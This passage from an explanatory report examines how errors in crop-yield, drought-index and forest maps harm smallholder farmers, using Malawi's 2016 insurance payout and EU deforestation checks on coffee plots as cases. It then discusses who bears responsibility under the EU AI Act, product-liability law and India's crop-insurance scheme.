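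Suppose a farmer has one hectare of maize, normally harvests 2 tonnes worth $250 each, and pays a premium of $30. If the modelled district yield falls below 1.4 tonnes per hectare, the policy pays $250 per tonne of shortfall.

| Modelled district yield | Farmer's harvest | Value of harvest | Payout | Income after premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 t | 2.0 t | $500 | $0 | $470 |
| 0.8 t | 0.8 t | $200 | $150 | $320 |
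| 1.5 t | 0.4 t | $100 | $0 | $70 |
| 0.8 t | 2.0 t | $500 | $150 | $620 |

In the third row, the farmer loses four fifths of the crop and gets no payout. The farmer would have had $100 without insurance but has $70 with it, so the policy made the worst year worse. The missed payout could be due to hail, pests, a dry spell that didn't affect the rest of the district, or a wrong assumption in the model about what farmers grow.

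In the fourth row the insurer overpays by $150. If that happened one year in 20, it would add $7.50 a year to the cost of the policy, a quarter of the premium, and the insurer would probably pass that on to all its customers. Missed payouts of the same size and frequency would offset this in the insurer's accounts, but not for the farmer, who needs $150 far more after harvesting 0.4 tonnes than after harvesting 2.

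Averaging over a large area makes basis risk worse. Malawi's government held contracts tied to a national drought index for four years, and they never paid out despite droughts, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid. Whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold.

### Malawi's drought policy of 2015–16

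Malawi bought cover for the 2015–16 season from the insurance company of African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union. The premium was $4.7 million. ARC's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to calculate whether a reference crop received the water it needed, estimates from population data how many people a shortfall affects, and converts that number into the cost of helping them. Unlike most of the models in earlier sections, it is not a learned model. Malawi would receive a share of any estimated cost above $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million people, up to a payout of $30 million.

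In April 2016 Malawi's president declared a state of emergency. In May the government, with UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated 20,594, so the policy paid nothing. The model also placed those people in the central region, while field studies found the worst damage in the south.

ARC checked the satellite rainfall against Malawi's rain gauges, and the two agreed. According to African Risk Capacity (2016), the error came from the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Household surveys and fieldwork with Malawian researchers found that many farmers had switched to a 90-day maize. Reeves puts the share of short-season maize at 60%.

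An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 250 mm of rain falls in the first 90 days after sowing and 200 mm in the next 40. A 130-day maize that needs 500 mm gets 90% of its water. A 90-day maize that needs 380 mm gets only 66%, because the later rain falls after its season has ended. The mistake resembles concept shift, although no training was involved, because the same rainfall had come to produce a different harvest. Reeves reports that ARC's interim analysis suggested the mistake arose because the people who set up the model had concentrated on reproducing past droughts instead of current farming.

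Correcting the crop raised the model's figure to about 2 million people. ARC issued an amended policy and in November 2016 announced a payout of about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi declared an emergency. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August.

The two sides disagree about how the revision came about. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused to review the decision and that the government had to take its case to the board. ARC said there was no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop, but confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing payout decisions. ARC considers the model robust when its inputs are right, but Reeves objects that the model ignores rising food prices, the after-effects of earlier disasters, and the crop's growth stage when a dry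 spell comes.

Even with a perfect model, the policy's $30 million cap would have limited the payout. At the threshold, the cost per person is about $42, so 2 million people would cost roughly $84 million, or $26 million above the threshold. The $8.1 million payout is a little under a third of that excess. Applying the same share to the excess for 6.5 million people would give about $68 million, well over the cap. The government's response plan cost $395 million, so the largest possible payout would have covered 8% of it. The actual payout covered 2%, or about $1.25 for each person in need.

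The maize error therefore delayed the $8.1 million by up to eight months, and may have deprived Malawi of as much as $22 million more if the corrected model still counted too few people. Malawi received $3.4 million more than it had paid in premium, but Reeves counts the result as an economic loss. The delay hurt households. Women in two districts told Reeves that some had turned to sex work to buy food, though no one can say how much of this hardship an earlier payout would have prevented.

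Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season. It had cover again by 2024, when ARC paid it $11.2 million after another drought, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. The index doesn't always err against the insured. In 2014–15, three other countries received $26 million for premiums of $8 million.

### Insurance based on learned yield models

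An insurer could replace the crop-water model with one trained to predict yields from satellite images. No one would then have to specify the length of the maize season, but the predictions would shrink toward the average, the same error that makes poor places look less poor. Suppose a policy should pay when yields fall more than 1.5 standard deviations below average, which happens in about 7% of years if yields follow a bell curve. With an R² of 0.6, the model's predictions would fall that low in fewer than 3% of years, so the policy would pay less than half as often as it should.

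The insurer can correct how often it pays out by setting the trigger from the model's own past predictions, so that the lowest 7% lead to a payout. Some payouts would still come in the wrong years. In a country without training data, the problem may be impossible to correct, since Adjei's maize models had negative R² values in such countries. A policy based on them would have little connection with the harvest.

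Other designs try to shorten the delay. ARC has designed a product for farmers in dry parts of Malawi and Zambia that pays when forecasts predict a drought, before any crop has failed. Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* uses an economic model and interviews or other qualitative evidence to project the product's costs and benefits, rather than measuring what farmers gained. Paying on a forecast also adds another source of basis risk, because the forecast can be wrong even if the crop model is right.

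Payouts may also bypass the household. An earlier Malawian scheme required groundnut growers to buy insurance to get a loan. Nine of 1,707 farmers qualified for a payout, and the money went straight to the bank.

### How a coffee plot becomes a cleared forest

The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood. Importers must give the coordinates of the land where these goods were produced. They must also show that production was legal and that nobody turned forest into farmland there after 31 December 2020. After two postponements, the rule applies to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026. Small and micro businesses have until 30 June 2027, except for products already covered by the older timber rules, according to EY (2026). FoodNavigator's *Will the EUDR block smallholder farms from Europe?* (2026), published on 2 December, predicts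 no further delay short of an international crisis.

The regulation defines forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees over 5 metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. It excludes farmland, including crops grown under trees. A shaded coffee plot that existed in 2020 was therefore not forest, however many trees it had. *Beyond imperfect maps* (van Noordwijk, Dewi and colleagues, 2025) points out that satellites can observe tree cover but not whether this exclusion applies.

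A false flag arises in two steps. First, a map of forest in 2020 shows the plot as forest, because the canopy hides the coffee. Then an importer enters the plot's coordinates as a coffee farm, and software compares them with the map. Someone seems to have cleared the forest since 2020 to grow coffee, even though the plot was already a coffee farm then. If the farmer has pruned or replaced some shade trees since 2020, a satellite may detect a loss of tree cover, which appears to confirm the clearing.

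The European Commission's Joint Research Centre made a forest map to help with these checks, and its method explains some of the errors. *GFC2020* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which combines several maps of tree cover and then removes trees that don't count as forest, such as orchards and city parks. The team removed shade-grown crops where the land had potential for agroforestry and satellites had also detected past tree loss linked to farming. This step accounted for only 2.45 million of the 578 million hectares removed. A garden whose canopy has stood undisturbed for decades shows no such loss, so the step is least likely to help the farmers who have kept their trees longest.

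To match the legal definition, the map fills gaps of less than half a hectare inside larger forests. Ethiopian coffee parcels are typically smaller than that, according to the Ethiopian Coffee and Tea Authority's *From Bean to Cup* (2026). An isolated plot of this size in a forest would therefore appear as forest even if the model had classified every pixel correctly. Neighbouring plots that together exceed half a hectare would not be filled in.

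### Measured rates of false forest

In the map's global accuracy test, 18% of the area shown as forest was not forest, with 24.6% in Africa and 12.5% in Asia. These figures measure the map's precision, not a coffee farmer's chance of a false flag. To measure that chance, researchers have to count how many known farms the map shows as forest. In the accuracy test, the map showed forest at about 20% of the sample points with trees in agricultural use, which gives a rough indication.

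Studies of particular crops and countries report a wide range of results. Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025) describes initial results from Mexico, where Melvin Lippe and colleagues compared coffee plots of 1 to 5 hectares with the available maps. Fresh Cup's *Faulty Maps May Hurt Farmers* reports that the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, an agricultural research organisation, compared an EU forest map with coffee-growing areas in four countries.

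| Place | Land checked | Share shown as forest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 600 coffee plots | About three quarters | Mongabay |
| Indonesia | Gardens growing coffee, cocoa or rubber under trees | About two thirds | *Beyond imperfect maps* |
| China, Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico | Coffee-producing areas | More than half | Fresh Cup |
| Southeast Asia, southern China, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana | Rubber | 31% | Bourgoin and colleagues |
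| Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana | Cocoa | 6% | Bourgoin and colleagues |

The low figure for cocoa is probably too favourable. For cocoa and rubber, Bourgoin and colleagues used another model's maps as the reference and counted only land where that model's confidence in the crop was at least 90%. Shaded cocoa is harder to recognise, so much of it may be missing from the comparison. The high figures may err in the other direction, because researchers tend to study places where they expect problems. According to the report on Mexico, many of the plots there were decades old, but it is unclear whether all of them were.

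Errors also differ within countries. *Avoiding Access Inequity Due to Classification Errors in Zero-deforestation Value Chains* (Gallemore, Berecha and colleagues, 2025) checked five global maps against field observations in Ethiopia and Tanzania and found high error rates in some coffee areas, particularly where coffee grows under shade.

*Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third version of the EU map, dated November 2025, is more accurate overall, so the figures for version 2 may overstate the newer version's errors. Local data can also help. A project by the development organisation Solidaridad combined sharper images with field data and reduced false positives on small coffee and cocoa farms to between 4% and 11%, according to its report *Mitigating False Positives in Agroforestry Supply Chains* (2026).

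Even a 4% chance of a false flag per plot adds up in a shipment that combines many farms. If 100 plots are all compliant and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or more than 98%. Importers used to mix certified and ordinary goods in transit, but under the new rule everything in the mixture has to comply, so they will have to clear or leave out flagged plots in nearly every such shipment.

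Using several deforestation-detection services doesn't settle whether a plot was cleared, because they can disagree. Patterson (2026) reports in *Compliance in every cup?* that the research group AidData tested six services on coffee plots in Honduras. All six found no clearing at just over 80% of sites. At least one reported clearing at each of the other sites, but all six never did at the same site. Even if no plot had been cleared, six services with independent errors would produce this result if each wrongly flagged just under 4% of plots. A buyer who rejected every plot flagged by any service would still lose about a fifth of the farms.

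### How to contest a flag

The EU map is officially not mandatory, not exclusive and not legally binding. Whether a plot falls inside or outside the map's forest area does not by itself determine whether it complies with the rule. Bourgoin and colleagues expect most wrongly flagged plots to face only further checks, in which better local data will show that the land was farmed. They advise importers to use national maps, field visits or photographs with coordinates.

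In a rehearsal in September 2025, Belgian and French authorities checked a Belgian company's documents for four coffee shipments, from Brazil, Honduras, Uganda and Vietnam. According to the European Forest Institute's *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the coffee sector* (2025), the authorities sent two rounds of questions, then met the company to discuss the remaining issues. The burden of proof was on the company, which had compared the EU map with other forest maps. The institute suggests adding coffee maps, since a national map that shows a plot as coffee in 2020 is some evidence against a forest label. Free software from the FAO can check plots against many public maps at once.

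Supplying and reviewing evidence quickly may be difficult. The authorities said they would normally expect evidence on the day they asked for it, but the company said it kept many documents in the country of origin. The authorities also struggled to review the company's paperwork, which ran to hundreds of pages. The rehearsal was voluntary and doesn't bind either authority, so real checks may be stricter or more lenient.

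The exchange was between an importer and an authority, so a farmer's evidence, such as an old land record or a photograph of mature coffee bushes, would reach the authority only if the importer asked for it and passed it on. Lippe told Mongabay that the importer and the authority may also use different maps and reach different conclusions about the same plot.

Importers may find it cheaper to drop a flagged farmer than to investigate. Suppose an importer earns $0.20 per kilogram of coffee and a field visit costs $80. A half-hectare plot that yields 300 kg earns the importer $60 a year, less than the cost of the visit. A 50-hectare estate with the same yield per hectare earns it $6,000, enough to justify even a more expensive visit. Visiting the smallholder is easier to justify if one trip can cover many flagged plots, or if the importer plans to buy for several years, because it has to prove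 the state of the land in 2020 only once. A farmer who is dropped before shipping has no official decision to contest.

Further checks may not settle whether an area has been cleared. Analysts in the Honduran study couldn't always tell, even with field visits, drone images and specially ordered satellite images. Patterson concludes that farmers need a way to correct false positives. Gallemore and colleagues suggest paying farmers and cooperatives to help build regional maps as a public good.

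### Missed clearing

A map that showed less forest would protect more farmers, but it would also let through more goods from cleared land. The second version of the EU map missed 25% of Oceania's forest and 8.2% of the world's, or roughly 330 million hectares worldwide based on its published error rates. If someone cleared any of that land for coffee after 2020, a check that relied on this map alone would not detect it. The clearing would harm the forest, the people who depend on it and the climate, but the importer might face no penalty unless an authority discovered it by other means.

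Both kinds of error depend on how common clearing is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 coffee plots, 20 were cleared after 2020, and a map detects 18 of them.

| False-positive rate | Cleared plots flagged | Compliant plots flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| 4% | 18 | 39 | 32% |

Ignoring all the flags would let 18 cleared plots through, while rejecting every flagged plot at the higher rate would exclude 196 compliant farmers. A better local map would spare 157 of those farmers without missing any more clearing, which changing the threshold usually can't do.

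Strict checks can also affect forests less than one would expect from their cost to importers. At the time of the 2025 rehearsal, the rule did not cover instant coffee. The European Forest Institute warned that beans failing the rule could be sent to factories outside the EU and enter the European market as instant coffee.

### Losses so far

Malawi's loss from the late payout is documented, and ARC and its critics largely agree on the dates and amounts. The mapping errors on coffee farms are also documented, but their effect on farmers' incomes is not yet. Nobody can lose a shipment under the Deforestation Regulation until it applies, and in November 2026 Solidaridad still described the exclusion of farmers as a risk. The International Growth Centre's *Bridging the compliance gap* predicts the greatest difficulty for Ethiopians who grow coffee in forest and semi-forest systems, partly because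 their land is hard to map. The higher consumer prices that FoodNavigator discusses are also forecasts, some from companies that will have to comply.

Some losses will be hard to count even after the rule takes effect. An importer's declaration lists the plots behind the goods it sells, so a plot it rejected because of a bad map won't appear there. In the rehearsal, the authorities worried that companies might remove problematic plots from their data to hide real clearing. A record of every rejected plot, with the map and the reason, would help with that concern and also show how many compliant farmers had lost a buyer.

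## Who is responsible for regional errors

A coffee farmer who loses a buyer because of an error in a forest map could blame the agencies that never surveyed the district, the team that made the map, or the importer that relied on it. Each can usually blame another. The law assigns responsibility in only a few cases, so this section starts with what each party could have done to prevent the harm.

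| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it owes affected people now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey funders, and governments with farm registries | Which places have labels, and how old they are | Where surveyors go, and who may use the results | Seldom anything specific to mapping |
| Developer or publisher | Where the training and test data came from | The model, its default cut-off and its documentation | Very little for a free map, more for a medical device |
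| Agency, insurer or importer | Which decision depends on the map, and what each mistake costs | Whether to use the map, the cut-off, local checks and appeals | Whatever its contracts, programme rules and national law require |
| Farmer, aid applicant or patient | What grows in the field, or what the household lacks | Very little, beyond supplying evidence | Nothing, but this party bears the loss |

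The agency makes the decision, often without information that the farmer and the publisher have. The farmer knows which crop is in the field, and the publisher knows whether anyone tested the map nearby.

### Publisher, user or funder

One reason to hold the publisher responsible is cost. If testing a map in one country costs $5,000 and 20 agencies use the map there, they would spend $100,000 testing it separately, while the publisher could test it once for all of them. But testing in 200 countries would cost the publisher $1 million, much of it spent in places where nobody uses the map to make an important decision. It seems reasonable to expect a publisher to list the places it hasn't tested, and to test the ones where it promotes the map for a particular use.

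By that standard, the makers of the global field map did much of what they should have, including warning people who work in places like Arsi. An agency that ignored the warning would deserve most of the blame for a bad count, though the makers are still responsible for a default that leaves Arsi blank.

Others would hold the user responsible, because the user chose the purpose. A map can be accurate enough to estimate a national harvest but far too inaccurate to justify refusing one household's claim, and only the agency using it knows which it is doing. This argument is weaker when the publisher hides poor results or the agency has no one able to test a map. It also assumes that the user has a reason to prevent errors. An importer that drops a compliant farmer saves the cost of a field visit, so someone else has to enforce the duty. Sometimes the publisher and user are the same, as in Malawi,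 where the insurer ran the drought model and decided the payout.

A third view blames the funders and governments that left regions without data, since developers can't train on labels that don't exist. But a missing survey causes harm through a map only when someone uses the map as if the survey had taken place. Blaming whoever stopped paying would also treat a donor that funded surveys for forty years worse than one that never funded any. A government has a stronger duty to its own residents, especially when it uses the map to distribute benefits. A donor that pays for a benefits programme could set aside part of the budget to test the map locally.

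These duties can all apply to the same error. The publisher should disclose that its map does poorly on shaded coffee, and the importer should still ask the farmer for evidence before ending the contract.

### What to compare a map with

Errors should be measured against a perfect map, but since no agency can use one, it is fairer to assign blame by comparing the results with what the agency would otherwise have done with the same money. In Nigeria, the satellite map reached more poor people than the available survey. *Implementation of Yield Estimation System* (2026), by CSE, a research and advocacy group in Delhi, describes India's old way of measuring crop losses as slow, expensive and highly vulnerable to error and manipulation.

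The comparison has to be region by region, because the average can improve while some people become worse off. The table shows an invented programme for 900 poor households in the north and 100 in the south.

| Method | Missed in the north | Missed in the south | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old survey | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| New map | 270 | 60 | 330 |
| Map in the north, survey in the south | 270 | 50 | 320 |

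The new map is a large improvement overall, but southerners have a fair complaint, because the agency could have kept the old method in the south and missed fewer people in total. Comparing the map with no map is right only where the agency would otherwise run no programme. In that case, even a weak map may help, provided the agency doesn't treat a blank area as proof that nobody there needs help.

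### The AI Act's rule on regional data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of their intended use. The data must also be "sufficiently representative", and developers must identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. According to Recital 122, regulators should presume that a provider meets the relevant data requirement if it both trained and tested the system on data reflecting that setting. Good test results in a country left out of training would therefore not be enough for the presumption.

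Article 10 sets no minimum accuracy for any region. Its data requirements also depend on the model's intended purpose, which the provider defines, so a company that offers a model only for France and Spain doesn't have to collect data from Romania. This limit is sensible if the company states it clearly, because a Romanian agency then knows the model isn't meant for its country.

None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026.

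Most uses of satellite maps described so far will remain outside these duties even then. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it. The next table applies the list and the draft guidelines to several uses.

| Use of the model | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
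| Scoring people for public benefits | Yes | The list includes eligibility for essential public assistance |
| Ranking villages for aid | Unclear | The list refers to the eligibility of "natural persons" |
| Deciding crop-insurance payouts | No | The list includes only life and health insurance |
| Checking coffee plots for deforestation | No | The list has no such use |
| Identifying flood-prone regions | No | General forecasting doesn't direct emergency services |
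| Recommending where to send wildfire crews | Yes | The list includes the dispatch of emergency services |
| Detecting tumours | Yes, if device law requires an outside assessment | A separate rule covers regulated products |

The village map could still count as part of a larger system. Under the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. An authority that chose villages by satellite and then scored the applicants in them, as Togo did, might therefore have to show that both steps used suitable data.

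Farm loans are another borderline case. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but the draft guidelines exclude a system that assesses the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A lender could argue that a satellite estimate of a farmer's yield is business data. But the distinction between business and personal data makes little sense for a smallholder whose family eats part of the harvest.

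### People outside the European Union

Article 2 of the Act covers organisations based in the EU that use AI systems, as well as foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. It also covers people affected by AI systems who are "located in the Union".

A Belgian importer checking Ethiopian coffee for deforestation is therefore within the Act's geographic reach, but deforestation checks aren't a listed use. Togo's aid programme scored applicants, which resembles a listed use, but it was beyond the Act's geographic reach because the government, the applicants and the use of the output were all outside the EU.

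If a European public agency ran a programme like Togo's itself, the Act's requirement to use representative data might apply, provided that regulators counted foreign aid as public assistance. Togolese applicants would probably still have no right to an explanation. Article 86 lets people ask the organisation that made a decision what part a listed high-risk system played in it, but Article 2 applies the Act to affected people only if they are in the EU. Recital 22 also gives protecting people in the EU as a reason for extending the Act to foreign companies.

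### Why a patient may have a claim and a farmer may not

A separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the EU market after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers can't use a contract to escape this liability to an injured person, and under the directive's recitals they can't make a defective product safe by adding a warning.

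Most map errors fall outside the directive, although it looks like a serious threat to publishers who rely on disclaimers. Its recitals exclude information, such as the content of digital files, so a downloaded map probably isn't a product, though the software that made it may be. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Most importantly for farmers, it compensates for injury and for damage to property or private data, but not for a purely financial loss, such as losing a buyer while the coffee plants are healthy.

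A patient is in a stronger position because the directive covers personal injury. Suppose a cancer-detection program misses a tumour because its developer trained it on slides prepared differently from the patient's, and the disease spreads. Normally the patient would have to prove that the program was defective, but courts must presume a defect if the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If courts accept Article 10 as such a rule, showing that the training data didn't suit the region could help the patient win once the article applies to medical devices in August 2028.

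In 2021, before the AI Act, American, Canadian and British medical regulators published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that the data should represent the intended patients. Mapping has no comparable regulator that reviews a product before an aid agency or insurer can use it.

### India's crop insurance and other policies

India's general AI policy relies more on complaints than on data requirements. According to the law firm JSA (2025), it calls for companies to publish transparency reports and set up effective multilingual grievance systems. It proposes amending existing laws instead of creating a separate AI law (AZB & Partners, 2025). A complaints system in the farmer's language would be more useful than a technical report in English, but only if the farmer knows that a model affected the decision.

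India's national crop-insurance scheme has gone further in practice. It uses a system called YES-TECH to estimate yields from satellite and weather data. The government told Parliament that these estimates must have a weight of 30% in the final yield, alongside crop cutting, in which officials harvest and weigh sample plots. Suppose a policy insures a crop for 40,000 rupees and pays in proportion to any shortfall below 1,000 kg per hectare. If crop cutting correctly finds 800 kg per hectare but the model estimates 1,200 kg, the final yield is 920 kg, and the farmer receives 3,200 rupees instead of 8,000.

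blended yield = 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 1,200 = 920 kg per hectare

The shortfall drops from 20% to 8%, and the payout from 8,000 rupees to 3,200. If the model had full weight, the payout would be zero. Mixing the two methods limits the damage from a model error, but part of any crop-cutting error remains.

The scheme at least collects local evidence. Madhya Pradesh had 130,989 ground-check points by August 2025, according to CSE. Down To Earth's *Can technology make India's crop insurance payouts more accurate* reports that some soybean farmers there were still unhappy with their claims and that experts have called for independent assessment of the estimates. Basis risk could explain the farmers' dissatisfaction even if the model was right.

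The government also told parliament that nobody had raised a dispute over the 2023 monsoon season, the system's first. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a farmer who never sees the model's estimate can't dispute it. The scheme's *Operational Guidelines* have a chapter on disputes over yield data and crop losses, and the PMFBY (2023) edition refers to an appellate committee. Such procedures protect farmers only if farmers can start them and see both yield figures.

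The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) recognises that data collection methods can bias AI systems, but it is a guide for national policies, so a farmer can't enforce it. The Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code for aid organisations, includes a commitment to let people report complaints safely and to address them. A household that a poverty map left out could potentially use this process, but an organisation that fails to respond faces no automatic penalty.

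### Licences and the case against liability

Map licences do little to protect the people whom maps affect. The global field map has a CC-BY licence, and the current international version of that licence supplies material "as-is", with no warranty of accuracy, and excludes the publisher's liability for losses as far as the law allows. The models from *Fields of the Planet* have a non-commercial licence, which limits who may use them but doesn't prevent their use in untested countries. A farmer affected by an error isn't a party to either licence, so the disclaimers don't waive the farmer's legal rights, but neither licence provides a way to correct the error.

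A model's publisher could forbid its use in untested regions, but it would then have to find and sue violators. A blanket ban would also stop local researchers from running the tests that those regions need.

Making publishers pay for errors would give them a stronger reason to test their maps, but it could also lead them to withdraw free ones. Suppose a university team gives away a map, and 2,000 farms miss out on $100 each because of its errors. The team would owe $200,000 for a map that earned it nothing. It could avoid that risk by removing the countries with the fewest labels from the map, and these are often the poorest. The new directive will provide little evidence about whether this would happen, because it exempts so many free maps.

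Disclosing which countries a map was not tested in takes very little work, because the publisher already knows where its labels came from. But disclosure alone can let the publisher pass on the blame, since the agency may ignore the warning and the farmer may never see it. Disclosure works better if agencies also have a duty to check the map locally before relying on it to refuse anyone in a country marked "untested".

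Some liability could remain without driving away honest publishers. A company that advertises 90% accuracy in Ethiopia without having measured it there should pay for losses the claim causes. A company that sells maps can cover testing and insurance in its price, which a university giving maps away can't do.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal puts the farmer's knowledge in front of the person making the decision, but it reaches only people who know that they were refused. Suppose a map wrongly excludes 10,000 households. If the agency notifies half of them, 40% of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the number corrected is

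10,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1,600

Notifying everyone would double that to 3,200, but more than two thirds of the mistakes would remain. The agency should therefore also visit a random sample of the places it excluded. If the visits reveal a regional error, the agency can correct the decision for the whole region, including households that never complained.

To be useful, a refusal notice has to name the map and its year, give the reason, and list evidence that a smallholder could have, such as a dated photograph or a statement from a cooperative. The agency should pay for any field visit, because it chose to rely on the map and the visit may cost more than the farmer could gain. The agency also has to answer the farmer before the aid runs out or the buyer signs with someone else.

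At present, farmers mostly depend on the buyer, insurer or agency being willing to reconsider. They may have a claim under national law, but a court case can easily cost more than a season's income. The AI Act will let anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to a regulator, according to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. An Ethiopian cooperative could perhaps file such a complaint, but it would have to identify a broken rule, and using a wrong forest map in a deforestation check probably doesn't break one of the high-risk rules.
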